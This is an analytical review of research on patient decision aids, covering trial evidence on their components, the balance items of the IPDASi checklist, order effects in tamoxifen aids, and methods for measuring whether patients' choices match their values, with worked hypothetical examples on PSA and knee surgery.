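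The lowest P value (below 0.001) is for feedback telling patients when their first choice does not fit their stated values. Aids with this feature improved knowledge by 0.17 standard deviations, against 0.60 for the rest, but only two trials tested it. Those two trials happened to have similar results, which made their average look very precise. If results really vary as much among trials with the feature as among trials without it, a rough recalculation from the published intervals gives a P value of about 0.16. The same recalculation raises the P value for content control and knowledge from 0.008 to about 0.15, because only three trials tested aids without content control. The result for patient narratives and decisional conflict, which compares eight trials with 13, is less sensitive to this assumption, with its P value rising from 0.005 to about 0.03.

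The navigation result is another reason to be cautious about these comparisons. Aids reported to have menus or a search function did worse than the others, by 0.20 standard deviations in decisional conflict. But nearly every computer-based aid must have some way of moving around it, and Syrowatka and colleagues suspect that many articles didn't mention it. If so, the difference came from how researchers described their aids, or from chance. The difference for tailoring is only slightly larger, at 0.27, so it could have arisen the same way.

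The features also often appeared together. Of the 58 studies, 23 tested aids with five or all six features, so an aid with patient narratives would often have tailoring and feedback as well. The comparison groups varied too, and this alone could make a helpful feature look harmful. Suppose a website improves knowledge by 0.6 standard deviations over usual care, and a tailored version improves it by 0.7. A trial comparing the plain website with usual care would find an effect of 0.6, while a trial comparing the tailored version with the plain one would find 0.1. A reviewer who sorts these trials by feature will see 0.1 with tailoring and 0.6 without it, although tailoring helped. This could easily have happened in the 58 studies, since 29 used an alternative aid as the comparison and 18 used usual care.

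### Randomising patients to versions of one aid

A trial that randomises patients to the plain or the tailored version avoids these problems. The rest of the aid stays the same and both groups take the same test, so any difference beyond chance is due to tailoring. Such a trial can also detect smaller effects than a comparison between trials. A comparison of 18 trials, half with a feature and half without, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation if their results vary as much as Syrowatka and colleagues' knowledge results. That difference is nearly as large as the whole average effect of a computer-based aid. A single trial with 500 patients could detect a difference half that size with the same probability.

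A *factorial trial* tests two or more features at once. For example, each man might receive one of four versions of a PSA website: plain, tailored, with stories, or with both. If 500 men take part, 250 have tailoring and 250 do not, and the same is true of stories. Each comparison uses all 500 men, so the trial can test both features with few more men than it would need to test one. It can also test whether stories do more harm in a tailored aid, though a reliable answer would take more men.

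Completed factorial trials of decision aids are hard to find, even from 2020 onwards, but there are simpler trials of single components. *Interventions that Facilitate Shared Decision-Making in Cancers with Active Surveillance*, a review of 12 trials, includes two from 2012 on prostate cancer. Diefenbach's trial compared usual care, an online health centre, and a tailored version of the same centre. It had only 72 participants, or about 24 per group if the groups were equal, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between the two versions. Feldman-Stewart's trial gave 156 patients a computer-based aid with or without exercises for clarifying values, and measured decisional conflict, preparation for the decision and regret.

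The protocol *Evidence-Based Decision Aid for Patients With Parkinson Disease* describes a trial of patient narratives in people without a medical background. One group gets only factual information, another also reads about patients' reasons for their choices, and a third reads about how treatment turned out for patients. The third group's stories show good and bad outcomes in proportion to the treatment's real success rate, which is useful because unrepresentative stories are one suspected reason narratives do harm. The investigators expected both kinds of story to help, the opposite of what the comparison across trials suggests. Adding a fourth group that read both kinds would have made the trial factorial.

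Other recent trials address different questions. Fagerlin, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues (2021), in *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, compared two whole aids. Such a trial can show which aid a clinic should use, but if the aids differ in several ways, it can't show which difference mattered. If both aids had IPDASi scores, the trial could still add one pair to the regression on gaps in score. Knudsen, Søndergaard and colleagues (2024) have published a protocol, *Impact of timing and format of patient decision aids*, for a randomised trial in breast cancer. The trial focuses mainly on how involved patients are in the decision and how well prepared they are for it. A checklist couldn't score the timing of an aid, because timing is not a property of the aid itself.

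### The search for active ingredients

Researchers call the components that produce an intervention's effect its *active ingredients*. Behaviour change research offers one way to identify them. According to Syrowatka and colleagues, Abraham and Michie first drew up a standard list of techniques, and researchers then used the list in a meta-regression to find which techniques were associated with success in programmes on healthy eating and physical activity. Syrowatka and colleagues proposed their own classification partly so that trial reports would describe decision aids in the same terms.

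Some of the data for such an analysis already exist. The 2017 Cochrane reviewers recorded what the aids in their 105 trials contained. About 66% gave guidance in the steps of making a decision, 57% had an explicit method for clarifying values and 41% included other people's experiences. These features vary enough between aids for a regression to compare them. The effect of including probabilities would be harder to study, because only about 11 aids lacked them. The reviewers' own subgroup analysis compared aids used before the consultation with aids used during it, and found similar gains in knowledge and risk perception. An analysis for the 2009 edition compared videos and computer programs with booklets and pamphlets, and it did not change the review's findings.

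In *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, an IPDAS review of how trials measure success, Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013) point out that the trials were not designed to show which components of an aid produce its effect. They also found that researchers had written 36 of 59 knowledge questionnaires from scratch for a single study, which makes it hard to separate differences between aids from differences between tests. They listed which components matter most as a question for future research. Yen and colleagues' later review did not answer it either, so developers of a new aid still have little trial evidence on which components they could leave out.

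## Balanced presentation and what readers take from it

Few developers would give up balance, whatever trials showed about other components. A leaflet that plays up one option is advertising, and the objection to that doesn't depend on trial evidence. But readers can still come away from a balanced leaflet with a one-sided view, and IPDASi raters wouldn't detect this because they assess only the leaflet.

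### What the balance items require

The 2006 checklist had a separate dimension for balance. Volk and colleagues say its items moved into the information dimension when the checklist became IPDASi, but version 3 has one balance item there and another under probabilities. In Elwyn and colleagues' wording, the information item requires an aid to show negative and positive features in equal detail, "for example using similar fonts, order, and display of statistical information". The probabilities item requires "balanced information about event or outcome probabilities to limit framing biases". A framing bias occurs when people react differently to "90 in 100 survive" and "10 in 100 die", although both describe the same result. An aid can limit this bias by giving both figures.

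A rater can check whether a decision aid is balanced without meeting a patient. A PSA booklet that shows lives saved in a colour chart but mentions incontinence only in a line of small print would score low, while one that uses the same chart for both would score high.

That list includes "order", but benefits and harms can't both come first. The sensible reading is that every option should follow the same order. If an aid lists benefits before harms for having the test, it should do the same for not having it. An aid that follows this rule passes whether benefits or harms come first. In the IPDAS background chapter *Balancing the Presentation of Information and Options*, Stalmeier, Volk and colleagues (2012) acknowledge the wider difficulty that information has to be framed somehow, and many ways of framing it influence people.

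Balance also has little effect on the total score. Moving either balance item from 1 to 4 raises a treatment aid's total by about 1.4 points, because each is one of eight items in one of nine dimensions. An aid could get the lowest mark on both and lose less than 3 points out of 100, which is within the error of a score from two raters. A high total is therefore weak evidence of balance. The minimum standards require equal detail for certification but don't cover framing.

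### A balanced booklet and a tilted reader

A hypothetical booklet on PSA testing reports that for every 1,000 men tested regularly, 1 fewer dies of prostate cancer and 20 have lasting side effects from treatment. The two figures appear on facing pages, with the same typeface, number of words and drawing of 1,000 men. Each page also gives the complementary figure, so readers see that 999 men do not avoid a death from prostate cancer by being tested and that 980 have no lasting side effects. A second pair of pages presents the option of not being tested in the same way. A rater would have no reason to deduct marks on any balance item.

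Now suppose that, before reading the aid, the men believe that testing saves 50 lives per 1,000 and leaves only 5 men with side effects. The two pages are equally effective, with 70% of the men learning each figure and the other 30% keeping their original belief.

| Per 1,000 men tested | Booklet's figure | Belief before reading | Average belief after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 1 | 50 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.7 |
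| Men with lasting side effects | 20 | 5 | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5 |

After reading the booklet, men think on average that the test saves about as many men as it harms, but the booklet's figures are 20 harmed for each one saved. This is still a large improvement, because the same men used to think that testing saved ten for every one it harmed. A trial would report that correct answers rose from 0% to 70% on both questions. Every remaining wrong answer errs in favour of the test, even though the result looks excellent and even. Researchers would notice this only if they recorded the direction of the errors as well as their number.

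*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013), a review for IPDAS, describes a dispute about how developers should handle such beliefs. Some researchers think that an aid may try to counteract a bias patients already have, for example by putting a neglected option first or by telling patients what others with similar goals chose. Others want the aid to stay neutral and help patients consider every option evenly. The reviewers suggest that developers could address misconceptions in a separate section and keep the main text balanced. They also say that nobody has established whether balanced presentation alone is enough to counter what patients already believe.

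In the invented booklet, the separate section could be a paragraph explaining that most men greatly overestimate how many lives the test saves. If this raised the share of men who take in the true figure from 70% to 95%, their average estimate would fall from 15.7 to about 3.5, which is much closer to the truth. A strict rater might still take off a mark, because the booklet would spend more words on playing down the benefit than on anything else.

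### The same facts in a different order

Besides starting beliefs, the layout of a decision aid can bias what readers take from it. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*. They gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer an aid about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the chance of a first breast cancer but has side effects. They randomly varied several features of the aid in a factorial design.

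*Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge* (Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues, 2006), an earlier conference abstract on the same aid, lists five features and covers the 623 women who finished the survey. The women were 40 to 74 years old, and their average five-year risk of breast cancer was about 2.5%.

| Feature | Versions | Effects in the 2006 abstract |
|---|---|---|
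| Order | Risks first, or benefits first | With risks last, women worried more about side effects and thought them more common |
| Wording of risks | Total risk, or only the additional risk from the drug | With total risk, women worried more about side effects and thought them more common |
| Pictographs | With, or without | With pictographs, women thought their own cancer risk higher and side effects more common, and were less likely to say they would take tamoxifen |
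| Context | With the risks of other serious diseases, or without | With context, women were less interested in seeking more information, and the order of risks and benefits mattered less |
| Denominator | 100, or 1,000 | None mentioned |

Women who read about the risks first viewed tamoxifen more favourably than women who read about the benefits first. Both groups read the same facts, so the order must have affected the view of at least one group. Both orders would score the same for balance on IPDASi.

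This test assumes only that the order of the facts should make no difference, so nobody has to decide how favourably a woman ought to think of tamoxifen. But if the two orders lead to different opinions, it remains unclear which order biased readers, or whether both did. The test would also miss the problem with the invented PSA booklet if men held on to their starting beliefs equally in either order.

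Fagerlin and colleagues report P values but not the size of the shifts. The P values for worry about side effects and for how common the side effects seemed were both below 0.02. With 623 women in two equal groups, that implies differences of at least about 0.19 standard deviations. The shift is modest, but developers can avoid it without changing any facts.

Stalmeier and colleagues also report that, among women who got no information about other diseases, those who read the benefits first and the risks last had higher knowledge scores. A developer choosing the order by knowledge score would therefore have chosen the one that made tamoxifen look worse. That could be the right choice if these women liked the drug less because they understood its risks better, since the other group's view would then be the biased one. But the developer would be deciding how attractive to make the drug seem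 using a score that doesn't measure attractiveness.

The order effect disappeared among women who also read about competing health risks. This may be because figures for other diseases gave them something to compare both lists with, so their impression depended less on which list they had read last. Ubel and colleagues describe the effect as eliminated, while the 2006 abstract describes order effects as decreased for a number of measures. If half of the 663 women got the extra information, the margin of error for an order effect among them is about ±0.2 standard deviations, so a small effect could have remained.

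None of IPDASi's 47 items awards points for information on other diseases, so including the feature that removed the bias would not raise a decision aid's score. This information also made women less interested in learning more about tamoxifen (P = 0.01). A 2.5% risk may seem less urgent beside the risks of other diseases. Some people would see that as a sense of proportion and others as a nudge away from the drug, and the experiment can't show which it was.

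Developers can't solve the problem with a fixed rule about what to put first either, because findings on order conflict. *Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search* (2018) reports that past research found people judge treatments more negatively when the risks follow the benefits, which agrees with the tamoxifen result. But *"Order effect" in the provision of medication information*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, found that people rated a medicine more favourably when the positive information came first.

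### How researchers define and measure balance

The 2013 review defines balance as a complete and unbiased presentation of the options and the information about them, "in a way that enables individuals to process this information without bias". A rater can check whether the presentation is complete and gives equal weight to good and bad features, but whether people then process it without bias also depends on them, and may differ between readers of the same aid.

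Abhyankar and colleagues had to piece this definition together because only 12 of the 40 articles they reviewed defined balance. Six gave a reason for wanting it, but none referred to a specific theory. The definitions also differed. In the summary by Stalmeier and colleagues, one article treats balance as complete and accurate information in the aid. Two others define it by the patient's response, one as accurate recall and the other as a subjective impression that the aid does not lean towards one decision.

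*Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) updated the review and included 64 articles. Its longer definition requires the presentation to be objective, salient, transparent and evidence-informed as well as complete and unbiased, and not to favour one option over another. The presentation should also help people focus on the important elements and process the information, though this part of the definition no longer includes the words "without bias".

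Forty-two of the 64 articles measured balance quantitatively, compared with 10 in the earlier review, but only eight examined how an aid might bias its readers. Martin and colleagues recommend using experiments to test new components for cognitive bias, and objectively evaluating the beliefs of patients and content experts.

Little evidence links balance to outcomes. Abhyankar and colleagues examined side-by-side displays, which put options in adjacent columns and their features in rows. They cite research suggesting that people understand probabilities better from such displays than from information presented in sequence. Like the research on icon arrays, this supports a particular layout. It doesn't show that aids with higher balance ratings leave patients better informed or less swayed toward one option, and the reviewers considered it unclear whether side-by-side displays help people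 process information without bias. Martin and colleagues' call for experiments eight years later suggests that the question was still open.

### Whether an aid seems balanced

Most of what researchers know about balance comes from patients' opinions. All ten studies that the 2013 review analysed relied on users' ratings, usually on a five-point scale. The share of users who found the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%.

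The review's figures add up to 785 of 844 people (93%) finding the aid balanced in the six studies that used a side-by-side display, compared with 376 of 796 (47%) in the other four. The gap is too large to be chance, but the display may not be the whole explanation. The reviewers could not tell whether two of the other four aids also had one. Three of those four concerned screening for breast or bowel cancer, which many health services actively promote, so readers may have been quick to suspect bias towards screening.

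The studies also asked different questions. Some asked people how strongly they agreed that the aid was balanced, and others asked which way it leaned. On a scale from "clearly against" to "clearly in favour", only the middle answer counts as balanced. A reader who notices a slight lean will avoid that answer, but could still agree with a statement that the aid is balanced.

The 16% comes from *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?* (Griffith, Fichter and colleagues, 2008), which compared two versions of a video, one that discussed the option of not being screened and one that did not. The first version should be more balanced by the IPDAS definition because it is more complete. Viewers rated it as leaning only slightly less towards screening (1.8 against 1.6 on the balance scale, P = 0.05), and 16% of viewers called each version balanced. Most viewers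 thought the video favoured screening.

People who saw the more complete version also rated it lower on how clearly it explained benefits (3.4 against 4.0) and downsides (3.2 against 3.6), and on how well it prepared them to decide. A developer who went by patients' ratings alone might have cut the discussion of not being screened, which would have made the aid less balanced.

Perceived balance is a third thing because readers compare an aid with what they already know and expect. A PSA leaflet that never mentions overdiagnosis may seem fair to a man who doesn't know that screening can find harmless cancers. Another man, convinced that early detection always saves lives, may see an accurate account of the harms as hostile to screening. Most readers of the invented booklet, with its matching pages, would probably call it balanced, including those who came away with the wrong figures.

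A decision aid can be accurate and still get a low rating for balance. If the evidence for a test is strong, an accurate account will tend to favour the test, and readers who notice this have understood it. Ratings are still worth collecting because patients may spot loaded wording that the developers missed, and they are unlikely to trust an aid that seems to be promoting one option.

### Balance as protection against manipulation

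Defenders of the balance items can reply that the items were introduced to guard against biased aids, not to raise knowledge scores. Stacey and Volk recount that by 2003 there was evidence that decision aids could change patients' choices. Fewer patients had hysterectomies or surgery for herniated discs once they knew about the non-surgical options. Researchers regarded such changes as good if the aid was unbiased and the change reduced unwarranted differences in practice. But there was also concern that, without standards, people could use decision aids to present biased information. A biased aid might change choices just as much, and patients would have no way to tell it was biased.

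If balance scores did not predict knowledge, that would be no reason to drop the balance items. They let a clinic reject a drug company's one-sided leaflet in an afternoon, without waiting for a trial. A trial would be a poor way to detect the bias anyway, because readers could do well on a knowledge test drawn from the leaflet. A regression across published trials could not easily measure what the items prevent either, because few developers put a deliberately slanted aid through a randomised trial.

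A company that wanted to sell tamoxifen could still use the experiment's results to bias a decision aid. It could put the risks first, give only the additional risk from the drug, and leave out the pictographs and the information on other diseases. Every figure would be true, benefits and harms would have the same space and typeface, and the aid would probably pass both balance items. To detect the bias, someone would have to randomise a few hundred readers to different versions and compare what they came to believe, which Ubel and colleagues showed to be feasible.

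## Whether patients choose what matches their values

When researchers measure values-choice congruence, the same choice can count as a match or a mismatch depending on what they treat as the patient's values and when they ask about them. For example, a woman who reads about tamoxifen's risks first may come to like the drug, choose it and say that it suits her. A trial could count her choice as a success because it fits her opinion, even if the order of the pages produced that opinion.

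Sepucha and colleagues found that only 13 of the 86 trials in the 2011 Cochrane review measured whether patients' choices matched their values (congruence). Six used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Informed Choice, and the other seven used various approaches. One prostate screening trial measured men's values with a single question about how concerned they were about dying of prostate cancer.

### One patient, two methods

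Suppose a woman with osteoarthritis has read a decision aid and then had her knee replaced. Researchers mostly use the Multi-Dimensional Measure for screening decisions, but its three steps work for her too:

1. She answers factual questions about the options. She gets 70% right, which is above the midpoint, so her knowledge counts as good.
2. She rates how she feels about having the operation. On a scale from 6 to 30 she scores 24. The midpoint is 18, so her attitude counts as positive.
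3. The researchers record what she did, which was to have the operation.

Each step has two possible results, which makes eight combinations. Only two count as an informed choice: good knowledge with a positive attitude and the operation, as in her case, or good knowledge with a negative attitude and no operation.

The second method starts from her goals instead of her opinion of the operation. Mass General's *Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2014), from a hospital in Boston, has patients rate the importance of several goals from 0 to 10. The hospital's researchers had fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to data from earlier patients. Two goals predicted who had surgery: not being limited in what one can do, and avoiding surgery. The joint mattered too. With p as the probability of surgery, the formula is

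ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.25 + 0.584 × (not be limited) − 0.229 × (avoid surgery) + 0.968 × (1 for a hip, 0 for a knee)

The woman gives the first goal a 9 and the second a 6. The right-hand side is −4.25 + 5.26 − 1.37 = −0.36, so p is 0.41. Because p is below 0.5, the model predicts no surgery, and her operation counts as a mismatch.

The guide also describes a simpler check, which asks patients which treatment they wanted and compares the answer with what they got. Small changes to any of these methods can reverse the verdict on her operation:

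| How researchers judge her | Result | Her operation is a |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice, with attitudes split at the midpoint of the scale (18) | Positive attitude | Match |
| Informed choice, with attitudes split at the median of a very keen sample (say 27) | Negative attitude | Mismatch |
| The treatment she says she wanted | Surgery | Match |
| Prediction from her goals | p = 0.41 | Mismatch |
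| The same, if she rates "not be limited" 10 instead of 9 | p = 0.55 | Match |
| The original ratings, if the bad joint is a hip | p = 0.65 | Match |

The last row is odd because her goals are the same. In the original data, hip patients were more likely to have surgery than knee patients with the same ratings. That may be sensible, since according to the guide's answer key, 90 in 100 people have less pain after a hip replacement, compared with 80 in 100 after a knee replacement. It may also reflect surgeons' habits. A "match" here means that a patient did what earlier patients with similar ratings did. If surgeons had talked many of those earlier patients into operations they didn't need, the formula would count a new patient who had an unneeded operation as a success.

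On average, the prediction still tracks patients' preferences. Mass General reports a mean predicted probability of 0.74 for patients who preferred surgery, 0.59 for those who were unsure and 0.40 for those who preferred to avoid it. But the model uses only two goals, and the woman may have had good reasons that neither covers, such as being unable to tolerate painkillers any longer.

For some decisions, patients' stated goals don't predict which treatment they get. According to *Decision Quality*, Mass General's overview of these instruments, heart patients who felt very strongly about not being cut open were just as likely to have bypass surgery as those who felt less strongly. The hospital's team leaves open whether the questionnaire or the care was at fault. A model can still get a respectable score in such cases, because if 80% of patients have an operation whatever their goals, it will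 predict the operation for everyone and 80% will "match".

### How much of an informed choice is knowledge

Asking about attitudes has the opposite weakness, because a patient's attitude towards an operation is so close to the decision to have it that the two rarely conflict. *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test* reports that 99.2% of the pregnant women surveyed made a choice in line with their attitude, so a decision aid could have improved the match by at most 0.8 percentage points. Only 75.3% made an informed choice, because that measure also required good knowledge and some deliberation. In *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, fewer than a third of women made an informed choice, and nearly all the others lacked the required knowledge.

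Gains in knowledge alone could produce the pooled effect on informed choice in the 2024 Cochrane review, a ratio of 1.75. Suppose that 31% of patients pass the knowledge mark without an aid, and that 90% of those who pass choose in line with their attitude. Then 28% make an informed choice. This matches the share in the review's comparison groups, for which *Evidence Profile Q1*, from the Ontario nurses' association RNAO, gives 1,247 out of 4,517. Now suppose an aid raises every knowledge score by 12 points, about the average gain in the review. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, 54% of patients will pass. If 90% of them still choose in line with their attitude, 49% make an informed choice. That is 1.75 times the share without the aid, although the aid did nothing to improve the fit between attitude and choice. The real effect may have come about differently.

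Sepucha and colleagues had the same suspicion about earlier trials. Some used a version of the measure that combined what patients knew, how clear they felt about their values, and whether they had a definite preference. Decision aids were already known to improve knowledge and reduce decisional conflict, so the combined measure may only have reflected those two effects.

A dispute over one trial shows how little the attitude step can matter. *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (BMJ, 2010) tested an aid for adults with low education and split their attitudes into positive and negative at the median. Paul Hewitson objected to this split in a response to the paper. Participants liked screening so much that someone could score 27 out of 30, with the top mark on three of the six attitude items and the next highest on the other three, and still be classed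 as having a negative attitude.

The researchers replied that other cutoffs gave the same result. When they required at least 4 out of 5 on each item for a positive attitude, 39% of the aid group and 16% of the comparison group made an informed choice. When they replaced the attitude scale with patients' own sense of being clear about their values, the figures were 35% and 14%. This is a good response to the criticism that the result depended on an arbitrary cutoff. But replacing the attitude scale hardly changed the result, so patients' values can't have contributed much to it. According to Hewitson, 72% of the comparison group lacked adequate knowledge, so at most 28% could have made an informed choice, whatever they felt about screening.

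### What trials have found so far

*Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2016) examined 115 trials from the 2014 Cochrane review and found 18 that measured whether patients' choices matched their values. Eight used the Multi-Dimensional Measure, seven used a mixture of other methods and three didn't describe their method clearly. In the eight trials with the common measure, all on screening, patients with an aid were 1.48 times as likely to make a choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.16). Three trials with other measures could also be combined and showed no significant effect.

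In an earlier conference abstract, *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values* (2015), an average of 38.2% of patients made a decision that matched their values without an aid and 49.5% did with one, across the 11 trials with usable numbers. The figure without an aid ranged from 12.2% to 67%, probably largely because the trials measured it differently. Only four of the 18 trials found a significant difference between groups.

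Munro and colleagues call the effect small and positive, and think it may be underestimated because of small samples and inconsistent measures. They could be right, but the effect could also be overestimated, because the only significant pooled effect comes from the measure that counts knowledge. Three trials are far too few to show that aids don't improve the match between choices and values, so it remains uncertain whether they do.

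### Exercises that help patients weigh the options

*Values clarification* means sorting out what matters to a person in a particular decision. An *implicit* method leaves this to the reader, for example by describing the options vividly or inviting them to think about their priorities. An *explicit* method gives the reader a task, such as filling in a worksheet, ranking side effects or moving sliders on a website.

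*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles with randomised trials of 43 explicit methods of clarifying patients' values. Eligible trials had to test the method separately from the rest of the decision aid. Eleven of the 43 comparisons reported how many people chose against their stated values. Explicit methods reduced that share by 4 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 6) compared with implicit methods or none, so about one more person in every 25 chose in line with their values. The results were fairly consistent (I² of 28%). Explicit methods also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations in 14 comparisons.

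*Multicriteria decision analysis* did better than the other types (P = 0.01). In this method, users say how much each feature of the options matters to them, and a model calculates how well each option fits their answers. A man considering a PSA test might rate avoiding death from cancer at 8 and staying continent at 5, and the website would then show him which option best fits his ratings. In five trials that compared explicit methods with each other, methods that showed people how the options fitted their values also did somewhat better. But when Witteman and colleagues divided all the trials by whether the method showed this, they found no significant difference. Open discussions, which some researchers prefer to sliders and scores, did not produce strong results.

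Witteman and colleagues suggest a reason to be cautious about the winning exercise. It tells users which option fits their ratings, and the trial then checks whether they chose an option that fits. If a man simply followed the website's recommendation, his choice would count as matching his values even if he had set the sliders carelessly. A fairer trial would measure his values in a different way from the exercise.

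Many participants were also not facing the decision themselves. In the review's summary of individual trials, the only entries that report greater values congruence by that name come from experiments in which adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two hypothetical operations. In trials involving real decisions about flu vaccination and hormone therapy, exercises had no effect on values congruence. Witteman and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions in a sensitivity analysis, but they still want more trials with patients who have to live with the result.

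Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise that has users rate sets of features and adapts each question to their earlier answers. The exercise increased congruence between users' values and their choices, but users did not feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. Asking patients whether they feel clear is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether their choices match their values, and Witteman and colleagues advise against using the clarity questions on the Decisional Conflict Scale for this purpose.

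### One item among 47

Only one of IPDASi's four items on values is about asking patients what matters most to them. It is the only one of the four that Elwyn and colleagues kept in the short form. Raising the item's score from 1 to 4 adds about 2.8 points out of 100 to a treatment aid's total.

The item also separates aids at the wrong point for predicting congruence. A rater could reasonably give a 3, and perhaps a 4, to a PSA leaflet with the sentence "Think about whether cancer or incontinence worries you more." Witteman and colleagues' review would class that sentence as an implicit method, which is the control condition. A website with a full decision analysis could get the same score, so the item may not distinguish the methods that worked in those trials from the controls. The version of the IPDAS criteria in *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring* is even looser,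 because an aid can meet the values criterion either by asking people what matters most or by description.

*What information is used in treatment decision aids?* rated ten treatment aids with the short form; six met the item and four did not. That variation would let someone test whether patients more often choose what matches their values when an aid meets the item. However, no published analysis appears to give the size of the correlation between any IPDAS or IPDASi score and congruence. The 2011 conference abstract by Joseph-Williams and colleagues comes closest, but for this outcome it reports only that the correlation was not significant.

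Nobody has published a measurement of this correlation, so the claim that it is weak is an inference, though one with some support. One item, worth 2.8 points, covers the relevant feature, and that item may not separate strong exercises from weak ones. Even strong exercises change only about 4 choices in 100. But many IPDASi items concern information and probabilities. If aids that score well on those items teach patients more, their total scores could correlate quite well with informed choice, simply because that measure includes knowledge.

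The pooled Cochrane effect on congruence has an I² of 92%, so there is plenty of variation to explain. But with the 21 trials behind that effect, a correlation between checklist scores and congruence effects would have to be about 0.58 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Researchers would also have to leave out the evaluation item that gives credit for improving the match between patients' values and choices, and analyse that match separately from knowledge. Trials that publish only a composite of match and knowledge couldn't be used in that analysis.

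### Values that the aid helps to form

All these measures assume that patients have values their choice can match. But a man who has never thought about incontinence may have no settled view of how bad it would be compared with a small risk of dying from cancer, and he may form one while reading the aid. The IPDAS collaboration accepts this, since according to Volk and colleagues it describes decision aids as helping patients to "construct, clarify, and communicate" their values. An aid that helps patients construct values can produce a match by changing their values as well as their choice.

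Patients' choices can match their stated values perfectly even when a decision aid has influenced those values. In a hypothetical trial, a researcher randomly gives men one of two PSA booklets with the same figures, one dwelling on dying of prostate cancer and the other on living with incontinence. Readers of the first rate avoiding cancer as most important and have the test, while readers of the second rate continence highest and decline it. Congruence is 100% in both groups, but the groups started with the same priorities, so at least one booklet must have swayed its readers.

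There is evidence that decision aids and values exercises change the attitudes and values against which choices are judged. In the bowel screening trial, 51% of people given the aid had a positive attitude to screening, compared with 65% of those not given it. Witteman and colleagues also describe a trial by Pignone and colleagues in which men did one of two exercises about prostate screening. Choosing between packages of features slightly reduced the share of men who named dying as the most important feature, while rating and ranking features increased the importance of dying. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened. The same intention could therefore fit a man's values after one exercise and conflict with them after the other.

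Defenders of these measures can reply that goals depend less on the facts than attitudes do. Someone's attitude to a test ought to change when they learn that it saves fewer lives than they had thought, so the drop from 65% to 51% may mean that the aid worked. Goals such as staying continent should be steadier. When patients rated their goals for the hip and knee questionnaire twice, about four weeks apart, the reliability was above 0.72 for every goal except avoiding a long recovery (0.55), so they were evidently not making up new answers each time.

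This is a fair reply to the claim that there is nothing to measure, but a decision aid could still have influenced the answers. If a booklet permanently shifted a man's priorities, his answers would also be stable. To detect the shift, researchers would have to ask about goals in both arms of a randomised trial, ideally before and after the patients read anything. In the invented PSA trial, if the booklet had this effect, the two groups' ratings would start out alike and then diverge. The booklet couldn't affect ratings taken only beforehand, but the men giving them might not yet know what incontinence involves.

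Researchers disagree about how late to question patients about a decision. Sepucha and colleagues cite an argument for questioning them before they use the aid and immediately afterward, because a patient whose operation went badly may misremember how the decision was made. Others expect patients to keep reinterpreting a decision for months, and want to measure regret as well. In the hip and knee studies, patients whose treatment matched their goals had less regret and more confidence. In one trial that compared two aids, they also had less pain. A patient whose knee has stopped hurting is likely to be glad she had the operation, even if it didn't match her goals beforehand.

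Values that a patient forms with the help of an aid can still be her own if the aid is accurate and doesn't favor one option. You can't tell from a congruence score whether the aid meets those conditions, because people who read a slanted booklet may make choices that perfectly match the values they formed while reading it. Researchers have to check the aid's facts and run an experiment like Ubel and colleagues', but measure readers' goals instead of their opinions of a drug.

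## Breast cancer screening aids scored under two sets of priorities

Mammograms, like PSA tests, can detect cancer early but can also lead to false alarms and overdiagnosis. Hild, Johanet and colleagues (2020) searched articles published from 1997 to August 2019 for decision aids to help women at average risk of breast cancer choose whether to have a mammogram. They found 23 aids, which two reviewers scored on all 47 IPDASi items. In *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* (2020), Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput used the same ratings to rescore the aids, counting only the items they thought important.

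Hild and colleagues simply added up the ratings. CancerNetwork's *Strengths and Weakness of Decision Aids for Women Regarding Mammographic Screening* reports an average of 132.6 out of a possible 188, with scores from 85 to 172. These totals look better than they are, because an aid with the lowest rating on every item still gets 47 points. On a scale that starts at zero and ends at 100, the average is about 61 and the range is 27 to 89. Hild and colleagues considered only three of the aids high-quality. These were the three best and three worst dimensions:

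| Dimension | Average sum of ratings | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 6.8 out of 8 | 80 |
| Information | 26.1 out of 32 | 75 |
| Probabilities | 25 out of 32 | 71 |
| Evaluation | 4.3 out of 8 | 38 |
| Development | 12.6 out of 24 | 37 |
| Plain language | 1.9 out of 4 | 30 |

Hild and colleagues concluded that new aids need to do more for women with low health literacy. They may be right, but the plain-language score is weak evidence for this, because a leaflet that almost anyone could read would get the lowest rating if nobody had reported its reading level.

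### Five items instead of 47

Dowie and colleagues would keep only these five items:

- The aid makes it possible to compare the good and bad features of the options.
- It gives the probabilities of the outcomes.
- It asks patients to think about which features matter most to them.
- It describes how its developers selected or synthesised the research evidence.
- Developers field-tested it with patients facing the decision.

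All five are quality criteria under the minimum standards, so an aid can be certified without meeting any of them. Dowie and colleagues would not use any of the ten certification criteria to measure quality. They treat five of these as requirements for being a decision aid at all and the other five as redundant, because an aid that gives outcome probabilities properly should already cover them. This reasoning works for overdiagnosis, a possible outcome of screening, but less well for what happens after a clear mammogram, since a woman can know how likely each result is without knowing when she should come back.

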